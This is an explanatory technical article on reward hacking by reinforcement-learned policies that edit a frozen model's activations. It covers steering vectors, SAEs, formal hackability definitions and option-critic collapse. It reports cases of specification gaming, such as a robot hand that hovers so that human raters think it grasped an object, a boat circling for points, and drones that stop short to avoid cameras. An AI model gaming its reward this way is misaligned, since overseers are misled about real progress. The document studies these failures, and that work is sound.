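# Reward hacking by reinforcement-learned policies that edit another model's activations

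## Activations, reinforcement learning and reward hacking: the background

Reward hacking is a failure of optimisation in which a system learns to raise the score it is trained on, while the thing its designers wanted the score to stand for fails to improve or gets worse. In most known cases the system acts on a game, a simulator or a user. An intervention policy acts on a larger language model, called the base model, whose weights stay frozen. The policy is a small trained controller that reads the base model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it turns input into output), changes some of them, and earns reward when the base model's output scores well. Understanding which shortcuts such a controller might find requires some knowledge of how a language model turns activations into words and how reinforcement learning uses a score.

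### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel through which the layers pass their results to one another, and which does no processing itself. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

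Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small nonlinear network) then transforms what it finds at a single position. Leaving out some rescaling, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, one layer performs two additions on the stream h:

h ← h + Attention(h), then h ← h + MLP(h)

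Neither step overwrites anything. After the last layer, the stream holds the original token vector plus everything the layers have added to it. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

A final matrix, the unembedding, then converts the vector at the last position into one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, here in the form that An, Park and colleagues (2026) use in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*:

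P(v) = exp(logit of v) / Σ exp(logit of u), summed over all tokens u

If the vocabulary had three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program samples one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A change to the stream at one position can therefore spread through the remaining layers, through attention at later positions, and through the sampled token, which becomes part of the next input.

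### Steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features

Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can add a term to it. Activation steering does this while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a direction in activation space, and α sets its strength. The weights don't change, and the remaining layers process h′ as they would have processed h.

The usual way to find v is to compare activations. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the common methods. Activation Addition runs two contrasting prompts through the model, such as a polite one and a rude one, and subtracts the activations at one layer. Contrastive Activation Addition averages such differences over many pairs and adds the result at every position as the model generates text.

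Both recipes are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction and that the projection of h onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. If v has length one, steering raises this projection by exactly α. Researchers have reported such directions for concepts including truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since there is good evidence of nonlinear features.

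The projection moves by α as a matter of arithmetic, but the effect on the text has to be measured. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows. An and colleagues add that disturbing internal representations can damage fluency or reasoning. A controller that searches over edits can use any of these effects, including those that nobody considered when choosing v.

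Contrast pairs require the experimenter to know in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces a whole dictionary of directions. It starts from the conjecture that a model packs many more concepts into its activations than there are dimensions, so that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. The encoder maps an activation h to a much longer list z of non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds h from the few that remain:

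z = Encoder(h), ĥ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, zᵢ measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the zᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero. People or programs then label each feature, for example as "legal language", based on the texts on which it is most active. Steering with a feature means adding its decoder direction, scaled by α, to the stream, h ← h + αdᵢ, as the experiments in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) do.

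A feature's label describes when the encoder detects it, but steering uses the decoder to write the feature, and what the decoder writes need not match what the encoder detects. Papers also disagree on whether features steer better than plain difference vectors. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they can beat simple baselines, while *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* reports no clear advantage in comparable settings.

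### Learning from a score

In the methods above a person picks the vector and its strength. Reinforcement learning hands such choices to a policy π, a rule with adjustable parameters θ that gives each possible action a a probability in each situation s. Training samples actions, scores the results and makes the better ones likelier. The classic policy-gradient update is REINFORCE, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, derives in full. For a single action it reads

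θ ← θ + η (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and η is the step size. Moving θ in the direction of the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) makes action a more probable.

Suppose a policy chooses between two ways of opening an answer, A and B, each with probability 0.5. It has one adjustable number per opening, both at zero, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Training samples each opening once, and the answer starting with A scores 1 while the one starting with B scores 0. With a baseline of 0.5, the update raises A's number and lowers B's, and both changes make A more likely. With η = 1 the two numbers become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of A rises from 0.5 to about 0.73. Repeated over many samples, such updates can move a policy far from where it began. KL divergence measures that distance as the average, under the new distribution, of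 the logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old. It is about 0.11 for the step above. Designers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep a policy near its starting point.

The score enters this rule only as the number R. The terms that describe how the environment responds drop out in Murphy's derivation because they do not depend on θ. Anything that returns a number can therefore be the source of reward, including a unit test, a human rater or another language model. For the same reason, the update does not depend on how an action earned its score.

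### When a proxy is hackable

Designers rarely have a formula for what they want. They optimise a proxy reward, a score they can compute, in place of the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of when this can go wrong. Write proxy(π) and true(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under each. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

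proxy(π′) > proxy(π) and true(π′) < true(π)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a household robot with three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, while a robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and halves the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy also gives 1 for the bedroom, the two policies tie at 1 and no other pair of policies reverses the true order, so the proxy is not hackable. A proxy that rewards every room can still be hackable if the rooms differ in value. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each. Cleaning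 the attic and bedroom then gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning only the kitchen (2 versus 1) but a lower true reward (2.5 versus 3).

This robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in finite environments where every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Policy-gradient methods learn randomised policies, so almost any proxy one could write for them is hackable. Calling a proxy hackable is therefore rather uninformative, because it establishes that a bad step exists but not whether training will ever lead to it. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition arguably too strict.

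*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a definition that is easier to apply to an experiment. The definition starts from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, and requires proxy and true reward to correlate across the situations and actions that policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's tests, a few self-driving cars regulate motorway traffic. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes under normal human driving. The optimised cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward, based on total commute time, fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380.

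This version suits activation editing well because the unedited base model serves as the base policy. An experimenter can run the same inputs with and without the edits and compare the results on the true goal, provided they can measure it independently. Both definitions leave out a case where a policy doubles its score without changing performance on the true goal. People usually call that reward hacking too, and reasonably so, because anyone who relies on the score will believe in an improvement that never happened.

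Ordinary error and overfitting can also cause poor results. If the robot bumps into the furniture and leaves the attic dirty, that is ordinary error, and both the proxy and the true reward fall. If it has overfitted by memorising the floor plan of its training house, it will miss the attic in the next house, so testing on new inputs reveals the problem through a lower proxy reward. Such testing does not reveal a hack, because the robot still collects its reward by finding and cleaning the attic in any house while skipping the other rooms.

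Goal misgeneralisation is harder to separate from reward hacking. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, use the term for a system whose capabilities carry over to new situations while its goal does not. For example, the owner might correctly reward the robot for every dirty room it cleans, but all the dirty rooms in training have carpets. In a tiled house, the robot might then skilfully vacuum carpets that are already clean and ignore the dirty tiles. This would earn a low reward if anyone computed it there, whereas a reward hack earns a high reward while defeating the purpose, so training reinforces it.

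### The catalogue of specification gaming

Reward hacking is a form of specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal wording of an objective without achieving its purpose. Any optimiser can do this. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the best-known list of cases, covers evolutionary algorithms as well as reinforcement learning and includes only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor. The list had around 60 entries by April 2020 (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*).

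In one case of reward hacking, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, designers added rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same ones. A simulated hand that humans were training to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to them to be grasping it. Krakovna and colleagues trace different cases to incomplete descriptions of the goal, helper rewards that change which policy is best, fallible human feedback, and false assumptions about the environment. They expect better algorithms to make the problem worse, because a strong optimiser can find intricate loopholes that a weak one would miss.

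Sparse autoencoders provide a small example, although Barez and colleagues do not classify it as one. Training penalizes the size of the feature activations. Without a further constraint, gradient descent can reduce this penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder directions to match. The reconstruction stays the same, but the code is no sparser than before. This happens because the training objective is incomplete, and it involves no agent or reward. Researchers therefore usually fix the length of the decoder directions at one.

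The catalogue draws on existing lists and contributions from researchers, so it is good evidence of how varied these failures are but not of how common they are. On frequency, Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who wrote imperfect proxies by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues also note that the true reward can rise with the proxy at first, then collapse suddenly while the proxy keeps rising. An early check that finds both improving therefore offers little reassurance that they will not diverge later.

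Two further cases come closer to activation editing, because in each the optimiser exploited another working system. Skalse and colleagues retell how an evolutionary search for an oscillator circuit produced one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. A comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *Specification gaming examples in AI* describes an agent that practised inside a network trained to simulate a video game. The agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing, and when a fireball began to form, its movements put it out. The game's rules did not allow this, but the agent could do it by exploiting errors in the network.

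An intervention policy is an optimised agent that acts on another model's activations instead of on the world. Its environment is therefore a neural network that can already do much of the task, and its edits can set activations to values that no ordinary prompt would produce.

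## What an intervention policy is

Reinforcement learning describes a task by what the agent observes, what actions it can take, how the environment responds and what reward it receives. An intervention policy observes an activation in the base model and acts by editing it. The environment's response is the rest of the base model's computation, and the reward is the score of the finished output.

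### The decision process

Pick a layer and cut the base model there. Let F stand for everything up to the cut, which turns the text so far into an activation h. Let G stand for everything after the cut, which turns an activation into probabilities for the next token. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, cut a drone controller in two in just this way. For a prompt x and output tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, step t of the process is:

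observe hₜ = F(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

draw an edit eₜ from π(e | hₜ)

draw the next token yₜ from G(hₜ + eₜ)

When the output is complete, a scorer returns R(x, y), and training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to raise the average of R. If every edit is zero, the base model runs as usual.

The base model is therefore part of the environment. F produces what the policy observes and G produces the consequences of what it does.

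The earlier the cut, the more of the base model lies in G. An edit at an early layer passes through most of the network before it affects a token. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) instead edits activations just before the output layer, where G is one matrix multiplication and a softmax. An edit there shifts the logits directly, with almost no further processing by the base model.

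The policy also observes only part of the state. The state includes all past edits as well as the text, because later positions attend to earlier, edited ones, but the policy may see only a single vector. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Anatomy of Alignment* that a controller reading one layer cannot distinguish two computations that produce the same activation there.

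Designers compute the training update in one of two ways. If the edit is the action, the REINFORCE rule for a whole output becomes

θ ← θ + η (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(eₜ | hₜ)

If the edit is the action, the base model's token probabilities drop out of the policy gradient, as any environment's response does, so the base model can be a black box. If the sampled token is the action, the gradient of its log-probability is backpropagated through the frozen layers to the edit. This requires access to the base model's weights and makes the frozen layers mathematically part of the trained system, although they cannot change.

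### Existing designs

The simplest controllers don't use the observation. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning and added the same vectors at every token of every maths problem. This often came close to the accuracy of full fine-tuning. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) also obtained a fixed vector, but computed it in a single step from a batch of scored runs.

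The Steerer, an early controller that did respond to its input, edited Llama 3.1 8B while the model played tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. It read the board instead of an activation and set the strengths of 20 SAE features associated with the digits 1 to 9, which number the squares. The share of drawn games rose from 12.8% to 19.2%. In one position where only square 7 avoided defeat, the Steerer strongly amplified a feature for the number seven. This edit was sensible, but it suggests that the Steerer chose the move and the language model only output it.

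Its successor is Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), described in *The Anatomy of Alignment*. A one-layer network takes the activation as input and outputs a strength for every feature in the SAE's dictionary, most of them zero. Despite the name, the network is trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with an ordinary differentiable loss, so it fits the definition above only loosely. Control Reinforcement Learning, by contrast, trains a policy to select features token by token.

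Adapters are small trained modules inside a frozen network. Some change weights, but one, ReFT, edits activations. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes ReFT's edit as a low-rank linear function of the activation, meaning that it reads and writes only a few directions. Closed-loop controllers, such as CLAE, which Das and colleagues built for drones, choose a new edit at every moment of a robot's movement. The metacontroller of "internal RL" keeps each edit in place for several steps before switching.

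| Design | Observes | May edit | Training | Input-dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vectors (Sinii and colleagues) | Nothing | Residual stream after every layer | Reinforcement learning on correct answers | No |
| Policy Gradient Steering (Poupart and colleagues) | Nothing, once fitted | Hidden layers of a game-playing policy | One policy-gradient step on scored runs | No |
| Steerer | Tic-tac-toe board | 20 chosen SAE features | Reinforcement learning on moves | Yes |
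| FSRL (Ferrao and colleagues) | Activation at one layer | Any SAE feature at that layer | Preference loss | Yes |
| ReFT adapter | Activation at the edited layer | A few directions in it | Usually a fine-tuning loss | Yes |
| CLAE (Das and colleagues) | Selected SAE features, past edits, flight data | The selected SAE features | Reinforcement learning on flight tasks | Yes |
| Metacontroller | Activations | Residual stream, one edit for several steps | Self-supervised learning, then reinforcement learning | Yes |

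The designs marked "No" can have a large effect when their vectors are trained. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) took image generators that other groups had improved by reinforcement learning and measured how much of the improvement a fixed set of vectors could reproduce in the original, frozen generator. For the accuracy of text written inside images, averaged activation differences recovered 21.5% of the gain, while vectors fitted to match the improved model's output recovered 94.4%. Ferrao and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about fixed vectors, because the ones they tried lowered the training loss far less than their adapter did. But they got those vectors by averaging activation differences, without training them.

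The vectors contain no information about the prompt, yet they helped the generator write whatever phrase the prompt requested. The frozen layers made the vectors' effect depend on the prompt, because attention mixes the constant vector with activations that differ from prompt to prompt. When Meral and colleagues then trained such vectors directly on the reward, the gains exceeded those of reinforcement learning on the weights by about 4%. An image generator is not a language model, but together with the maths results of Sinii and colleagues, this is good evidence that even a constant edit can raise a score substantially.

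### A reward gradient where contrast fails

Poupart and colleagues show in a very small setting why optimizing for a reward can find an edit that the usual comparison of activations misses. Their base model is a small network that walks through a grid from a start square to a goal. It can take an upper or a lower route, and it learned only to reach the goal. The experimenters then wanted to make it prefer one route without changing its weights.

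Contrastive Activation Addition would subtract the average activation on lower-route runs from the average on upper-route runs. The choice of route happens on the start square, though, and there the network has the same observation in both cases. It therefore has the same activation h, and the contrast is

h − h = 0

The averages over whole runs do differ, because the network sees different squares after it has turned. That difference reflects where the network went and doesn't necessarily affect its decision to go there. The same applies to a language model at the token where two answers to one prompt diverge, because the text before that token is identical.

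Policy Gradient Steering uses the gradient of the action's probability instead:

v = average of (G − b) ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

Here π is the frozen network's own policy, o is the observation, a is the action taken, G is the return that followed it and b is a baseline. The gradient is with respect to the activation h. To see why it survives at the start square, suppose only two actions are available, up and down, and the last layer computes their logits as w_up · h and w_down · h. If p is the probability of going up, then

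∇ₕ log π(up) = (1 − p)(w_up − w_down)

∇ₕ log π(down) = −p (w_up − w_down)

If the upper route has a return of 1 and the lower route −1, with one run of each, the average at the start square is ½(w_up − w_down) for any p. Adding this vector to h raises the logit for "up" relative to "down", even though h was the same in both runs.

The measured results agree with the algebra. Without any edit, the network took the upper route with probability 0.43 and the lower one with probability 0.57. Given one demonstration of each route, Contrastive Activation Addition reached 0.40 when the target was the upper route and 0.55 when it was the lower, both slightly below the unedited network. Two more elaborate methods based on positive and negative examples stayed between 0.45 and 0.59. Policy Gradient Steering reached 0.82 and 0.83, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.78 and 0.86.

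The edit raised the probability of going up on the start square from 0.42 to 0.73. But it also had a side effect, because a fixed edit adds the same push on every square, including where that push is wrong. On the square directly above the goal, where the network has to go down, the probability of going down fell from 0.93 to 0.75, and the probability of going up rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The average path grew only slightly, from 4.36 to 4.51 steps.

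Poupart and colleagues also applied the method to a team in a football simulator, rewarding completed passes, an obvious proxy for playing well. Completed passes rose from 6.0 to 29.8 per match, while the average goal difference fell from +0.2 to −0.4. Results varied too much between matches to tell whether the extra passing did any harm.

### A learned controller inside a drone's controller

CLAE, short for closed-loop affine activation editing, is a much fuller example of an intervention policy. The base model is a frozen network that flies eight simulated quadrotors to their goals around obstacles. Das and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its activations and then ranked the features by how strongly they correlated with the behaviour in question, such as velocity. At every control step, a small policy reads the top features, its own previous edit and some flight data. It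 outputs a gain mⱼ and an offset cⱼ for each selected feature, and the edit is

zⱼ′ = mⱼzⱼ + cⱼ

The frozen network computes the rotor thrusts from the decoded activation. The gains can range from 0.5 to 10 and the offsets from −0.1 to 0.1. Training uses PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. The reward combines a task score with penalties for crashes and contact.

The three tasks were to follow a prescribed velocity, fly in square formations of four, and avoid surveillance cameras, which were absent from the base model's training. Das and colleagues averaged each result over 1,000 simulated environments. They also tested weaker versions of the policy, including one that could set only the offsets.

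| Measure | Unedited | CLAE | Offsets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity error (m/s) | 0.322 | 0.085 | 0.129 |
| Collision-free episodes, velocity task | 99.0% | 98.7% | 80.6% |
| Formation error | 0.280 | 0.086 | 0.096 |
| Collision-free episodes, formation task | 99.5% | 98.5% | 76.4% |
| Camera sightings per episode | 3,596.6 | 1,151.3 | 1,261.0 |
| Collision-free episodes, camera task | 99.1% | 96.5% | 45.8% |

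The full policy improved every task score at least threefold but made basic flying modestly worse. This decline was largest on the camera task, where the share of episodes with a collision rose from 0.9% to 3.5%. The share of drones that reached their goal safely fell from 92.4% to 91.2%.

With offsets alone, the score for camera sightings was almost as good, but more than half of the episodes contained a collision and only 35% of the drones arrived safely. It is not clear whether this counts as reward hacking, because the reward penalizes crashes and the policy may simply have failed to learn a better solution.

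One example run with many cameras comes closer to gaming the reward. The number of sightings fell to zero, and some drones stopped short of their goals. The reward for this task gives only a small weight to progress towards the goal, and a drone that stays away from the cameras is never seen. Das and colleagues accurately describe the behaviour as a trade-off between stealth and progress, and one would also expect it from a controller that maximises the score as written.

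### Fine-tuning, weight editing and prompt writing

Other methods can use the same score to change the base model. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by gradient descent. Weight editing changes them by a direct calculation, for example by adding a multiple of the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original ones. Either method leaves a single altered network, and recovering the original requires a saved copy. An intervention policy stays separate from the base model, so switching it off restores the base model exactly.

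Writing prompts for a model also leaves its weights unchanged, and the decision process is nearly the same. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) trains a policy that gives instructions to a frozen robot model, which turns camera images and a sentence into movements. The frozen model is again part of the environment, but the actions are sentences. People can read these sentences but not activation edits, and an edit can produce activations that no text can.

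Some activation edits, however, have an equivalent prompt. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* searched for a string of tokens that, placed at the end of a prompt, would produce the same activations as a steering vector for answering in German. The string reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly. For edits like this, the difference between editing and prompting is mostly one of convenience. Edits with no equivalent prompt matter most for the search for loopholes.

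### Why an edit acts like a weight change

The line between activation edits and weight changes is thinner than it looks. Take a linear layer that computes Wh + b, where W is its weight matrix and b a constant vector, the bias. Adding a fixed steering vector v to its input gives

W(h + αv) + b = Wh + (b + αWv)

Adding a steering vector to a layer's output has the same effect as changing the layer's bias. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to treat steering vectors and weight updates as special cases of one formula.

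If the edit depends on the input, the weight matrix changes as well. Consider a controller that writes along feature directions dᵢ, as FSRL does. For each feature it computes aᵢ · h + cᵢ, where aᵢ is a learned vector and cᵢ a learned constant. If the result lies between −τᵢ and τᵢ, the feature stays untouched. Otherwise the controller moves the result towards zero by τᵢ and uses it as the strength of that feature. Let S(h) be the set of features it touches for input h. The edit is then

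e(h) = Σ (aᵢ · h + kᵢ) dᵢ, summed over i in S(h)

where kᵢ is the constant cᵢ with τᵢ subtracted or added. The next linear layer receives h + e(h) and computes

W(h + e(h)) + b = (W + Σ (Wdᵢ)aᵢᵀ) h + (b + Σ kᵢWdᵢ)

Each product (Wdᵢ)aᵢᵀ is a column times a row, so it has rank one, meaning all its outputs lie along a single direction. A sum over k features has rank at most k, so the edit has the same effect on this layer as a low-rank change to W plus a change to the bias.

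LoRA, the most common method of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, also learns low-rank weight changes, but it adds one fixed matrix for all inputs. Here the sum runs over S(h), so the added matrix depends on which features the controller edits for each input.

In a two-dimensional example, let W double the second coordinate and leave the first unchanged, with no bias. One feature has direction d = (0, 1), a reads off the first coordinate, c is 0 and the threshold τ is 1. For h = (0.5, 1), the controller does nothing and the layer returns (0.5, 2). For h = (3, 1), the strength is 3 − 1 = 2, so the layer receives (3, 3) and returns (3, 6). Changing the layer's weights and bias gives the same result, since the added matrix adds twice the first coordinate to the second output, giving (3, 8), and the bias change of (0, −2) makes it (3, 6). The controller is therefore equivalent to changing the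 layer's weights and bias for the second input only.

Ferrao and colleagues prove this equivalence for FSRL, but the result is exact only for one linear layer and is just a guide for the whole network. The proof treats the controller as linear near a given input, which holds until a feature crosses its threshold, and it leaves out the residual connections. In a real transformer, the edit also travels along the residual stream to every later layer, whereas a weight change in one layer acts only there. A rescaling step also usually comes between the stream and the next matrix.

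Adila and colleagues work out where weight updates and activation edits differ. A transformer block returns its input plus the output of its inner network. Retraining the last matrix of that inner network changes only the second term. A linear edit after the block acts on the sum, so in general it cannot change one term without the other. When they trained both kinds of change together and forced them to learn different things, accuracy rose by up to 3.8% over the better of the two alone. *First-Order Steering* (2026) converts LoRA weight updates into activation edits. For each behaviour, it finds the single vector that best matches the update's effect over a sample of activations. This vector is the same for every input, whereas the update's effect depends on the input.

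### Frozen weights do not preserve behaviour

Freezing the weights offers no assurance about how the edited system behaves, because an edit can do much of what a weight change does. Xu and colleagues compared steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight updates in two language models at increasing strengths. As the strength grew, all three methods pushed the output further towards the target concept and made coherent, on-task answers less likely.

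Side effects of reinforcement learning carry over too. One of the image generators that Meral and colleagues studied had been trained to score higher on a model of human preferences. Training had reduced a measure of its colour intensity to 55% of the original value, and the variety among images for the same prompt to 52%. Fixed vectors fitted to this generator also raised the score of the original model, whose weights stayed frozen, but reduced its colour intensity to 54% and its variety to 52%.

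Das and colleagues argue that editing activations protects a robot's existing skills better than fine-tuning does, and their main result supports this. On the formation task, 93.5% of episodes were free of collisions after fine-tuning the drone controller, against 98.5% with CLAE. But they also tested a policy that could edit all 30 numbers of the activation directly instead of a few selected features. With the weights still frozen, only 66.6% of episodes were free of collisions, and 12.7% of drones arrived safely, compared with 89.0% after fine-tuning. Another version kept the selected features and changed only the probability distribution from which the policy drew its edits, which removed the limits on their size. It avoided collisions in 2.6% of episodes. In these tests, freezing the weights preserved the drones' skills only when the policy was limited to small changes to a few well-chosen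 features.

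## How learned hierarchies degenerate

An intervention policy and its base model form a hierarchy in which the policy chooses an edit and the base model turns it into tokens. Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning have trained two-level systems since the early 1990s, and the division of labour between the levels has often disappeared during training. In some cases the upper level takes over every small decision, and in others one part of the system does the whole task. The reward can stay just as high, so it may not reveal that the division has disappeared.

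### Options and the option-critic

A robot crossing a building can choose a new motor command every tenth of a second, or it can choose "go to the door" and follow that routine until it gets there. Sutton, Precup and Singh formalised such routines as options in 1999. An option ω consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy that picks primitive (one-step) actions, and a termination function β, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state. An upper-level policy picks an option, which runs until it stops, and then picks again.

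Most early methods first searched for useful subgoals and then learned a policy to reach each one. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how to learn the options' policies and termination functions directly from the task reward. Let Q(s, ω) be the expected future reward from continuing option ω in state s, and V(s) the expected future reward if the upper level chooses afresh. An agent that arrives in s while following ω can then expect

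U = (1 − β) Q(s, ω) + β V(s)

The derivative of U with respect to β is V(s) − Q(s, ω), which is the negative of the advantage

A(s, ω) = Q(s, ω) − V(s)

*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes A as the advantage of the current option over switching to a new one. Training makes termination less likely where A is positive and more likely where it is negative.

This worked well in a small grid of four rooms. The options tended to stop near the doorways, although nobody had marked those as useful. When Bacon and colleagues moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, the agent recovered faster than two agents without options. In the Atari game Seaquest, one of the agent's two options specialised in moving up and the other in moving down.

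### Options that last one step

In their Atari experiments, Bacon and colleagues found that training for reward tended to shorten the options. They had expected this, because primitive actions are enough to solve any task of this kind. An agent that chooses again at every step can do everything an agent with longer options can do, and it can correct a bad choice sooner. The reward therefore gives the agent no reason to persist with an option.

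The termination rule has the same bias. If the upper level always picks the option with the highest Q, then V(s) equals that Q, so the advantage A is zero for the best option and negative for every other. The update can therefore raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. Once every option stops after one step, the upper level chooses at every step, as an ordinary policy does.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, dealt with this by charging a deliberation cost c whenever an option ends. The justification is that choosing takes computing time, which the ordinary reward ignores. In the termination update, A becomes

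A(s, ω) + c

Suppose choosing afresh is worth 5.00 and continuing the current option is worth 4.99. The advantage of continuing is −0.01, so without a cost the update makes stopping more likely. Adding a cost of c = 0.02 raises the total to +0.01, and the update makes stopping less likely. If continuing is worth only 4.90, the total with the cost is −0.08, and the update still makes stopping more likely. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) interprets the cost as a margin by which a new option has to beat the current one. Bacon and colleagues had already added a margin of 0.01 as a practical fix.

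Longer options spread the cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step and the discount factor is γ, the average cost per step is

c (1 − γκ)

With c = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, an option that always stops after one step incurs a penalty of 0.02 per step, while one that continues with probability 0.9 incurs about 0.002.

Without the cost, the probability of termination in the Atari games quickly rose to 100%. With it, options in the maze game Amidar ran for long stretches and stopped mainly at intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction. The scores also improved up to a point:

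| Deliberation cost c | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

These agents considered only the immediate cost of a switch. When Harb and colleagues also counted the cost of future switches, the results were erratic, and one agent scored zero in Hero. DQN, a standard agent without options, had scored 740, 6,012, 401 and 19,950 in the same four games. The switching cost therefore repaired much of the damage, but these scores are weak evidence that the hierarchy helped.

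The right cost also depends on the size of the rewards, since a margin of 0.02 is negligible in a game where values run into the hundreds. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed cost with one that the system learns for each state and option pair.

### One option that never ends

A learned hierarchy can also collapse into a single option that performs the whole task. Each option's policy can observe the state and choose any primitive action, so one option can represent a complete solution. An option that does better early in training probably also comes to dominate because the upper level picks it more often and so trains it more.

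A deliberation cost can encourage this collapse because an option that never stops has the lowest cost per step. If the cost c is larger than anything the agent could gain by switching, A + c is positive everywhere. Designers therefore have to set c high enough to prevent constant switching but low enough to keep useful switches.

Either collapse is a form of specification gaming if the designers want reusable skills or a real division of labour, because the reward measures neither. It is not reward hacking if they want only a high score. To detect a collapse, they have to measure how long options last and how many the agent uses.

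### Giving each level its own reward

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) proposed a different way to keep the levels distinct. A manager sets tasks for sub-managers, which set tasks for those below them, down to a lowest level that acts on the environment. Each level learns to maximise the reward it receives from the level above. Commands do not need a predefined meaning, because the lower levels learn which behaviour earns reward under each command.

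Under the principle of reward hiding, a manager rewards a sub-manager for obeying, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. For example, a manager that has to get a robot to the exit might send its worker to the east door. The worker earns its reward for reaching that door even if the exit is in the west, and earns nothing if it disobeys and finds the exit.

Under information hiding, each level receives only the information it needs for its own decisions. A manager that chooses between rooms observes which room the robot is in, but not the robot's exact position or how the worker carries out commands. The worker does not observe the larger task that a command serves.

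These rules counter both kinds of collapse. The worker has no incentive to take over the task, because it gets no reward for completing it, and the manager cannot direct every movement, because it doesn't observe them. In a simple maze, Dayan and Hinton's hierarchy explored more efficiently than Q-learning, a standard single-level method. But someone had to divide the maze into regions in advance, and in most problems no such division is available.

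### How goals lose their meaning

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, let the manager learn its own description of the environment. Their manager is a neural network that turns each observation into a vector sₜ, the manager's state. It also outputs a goal gₜ, which is a direction in the space of these vectors. The worker chooses an action at every step and earns a bonus for moving the state in the directions the manager has recently set:

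bonus = average of cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ) for i = 1 to 10

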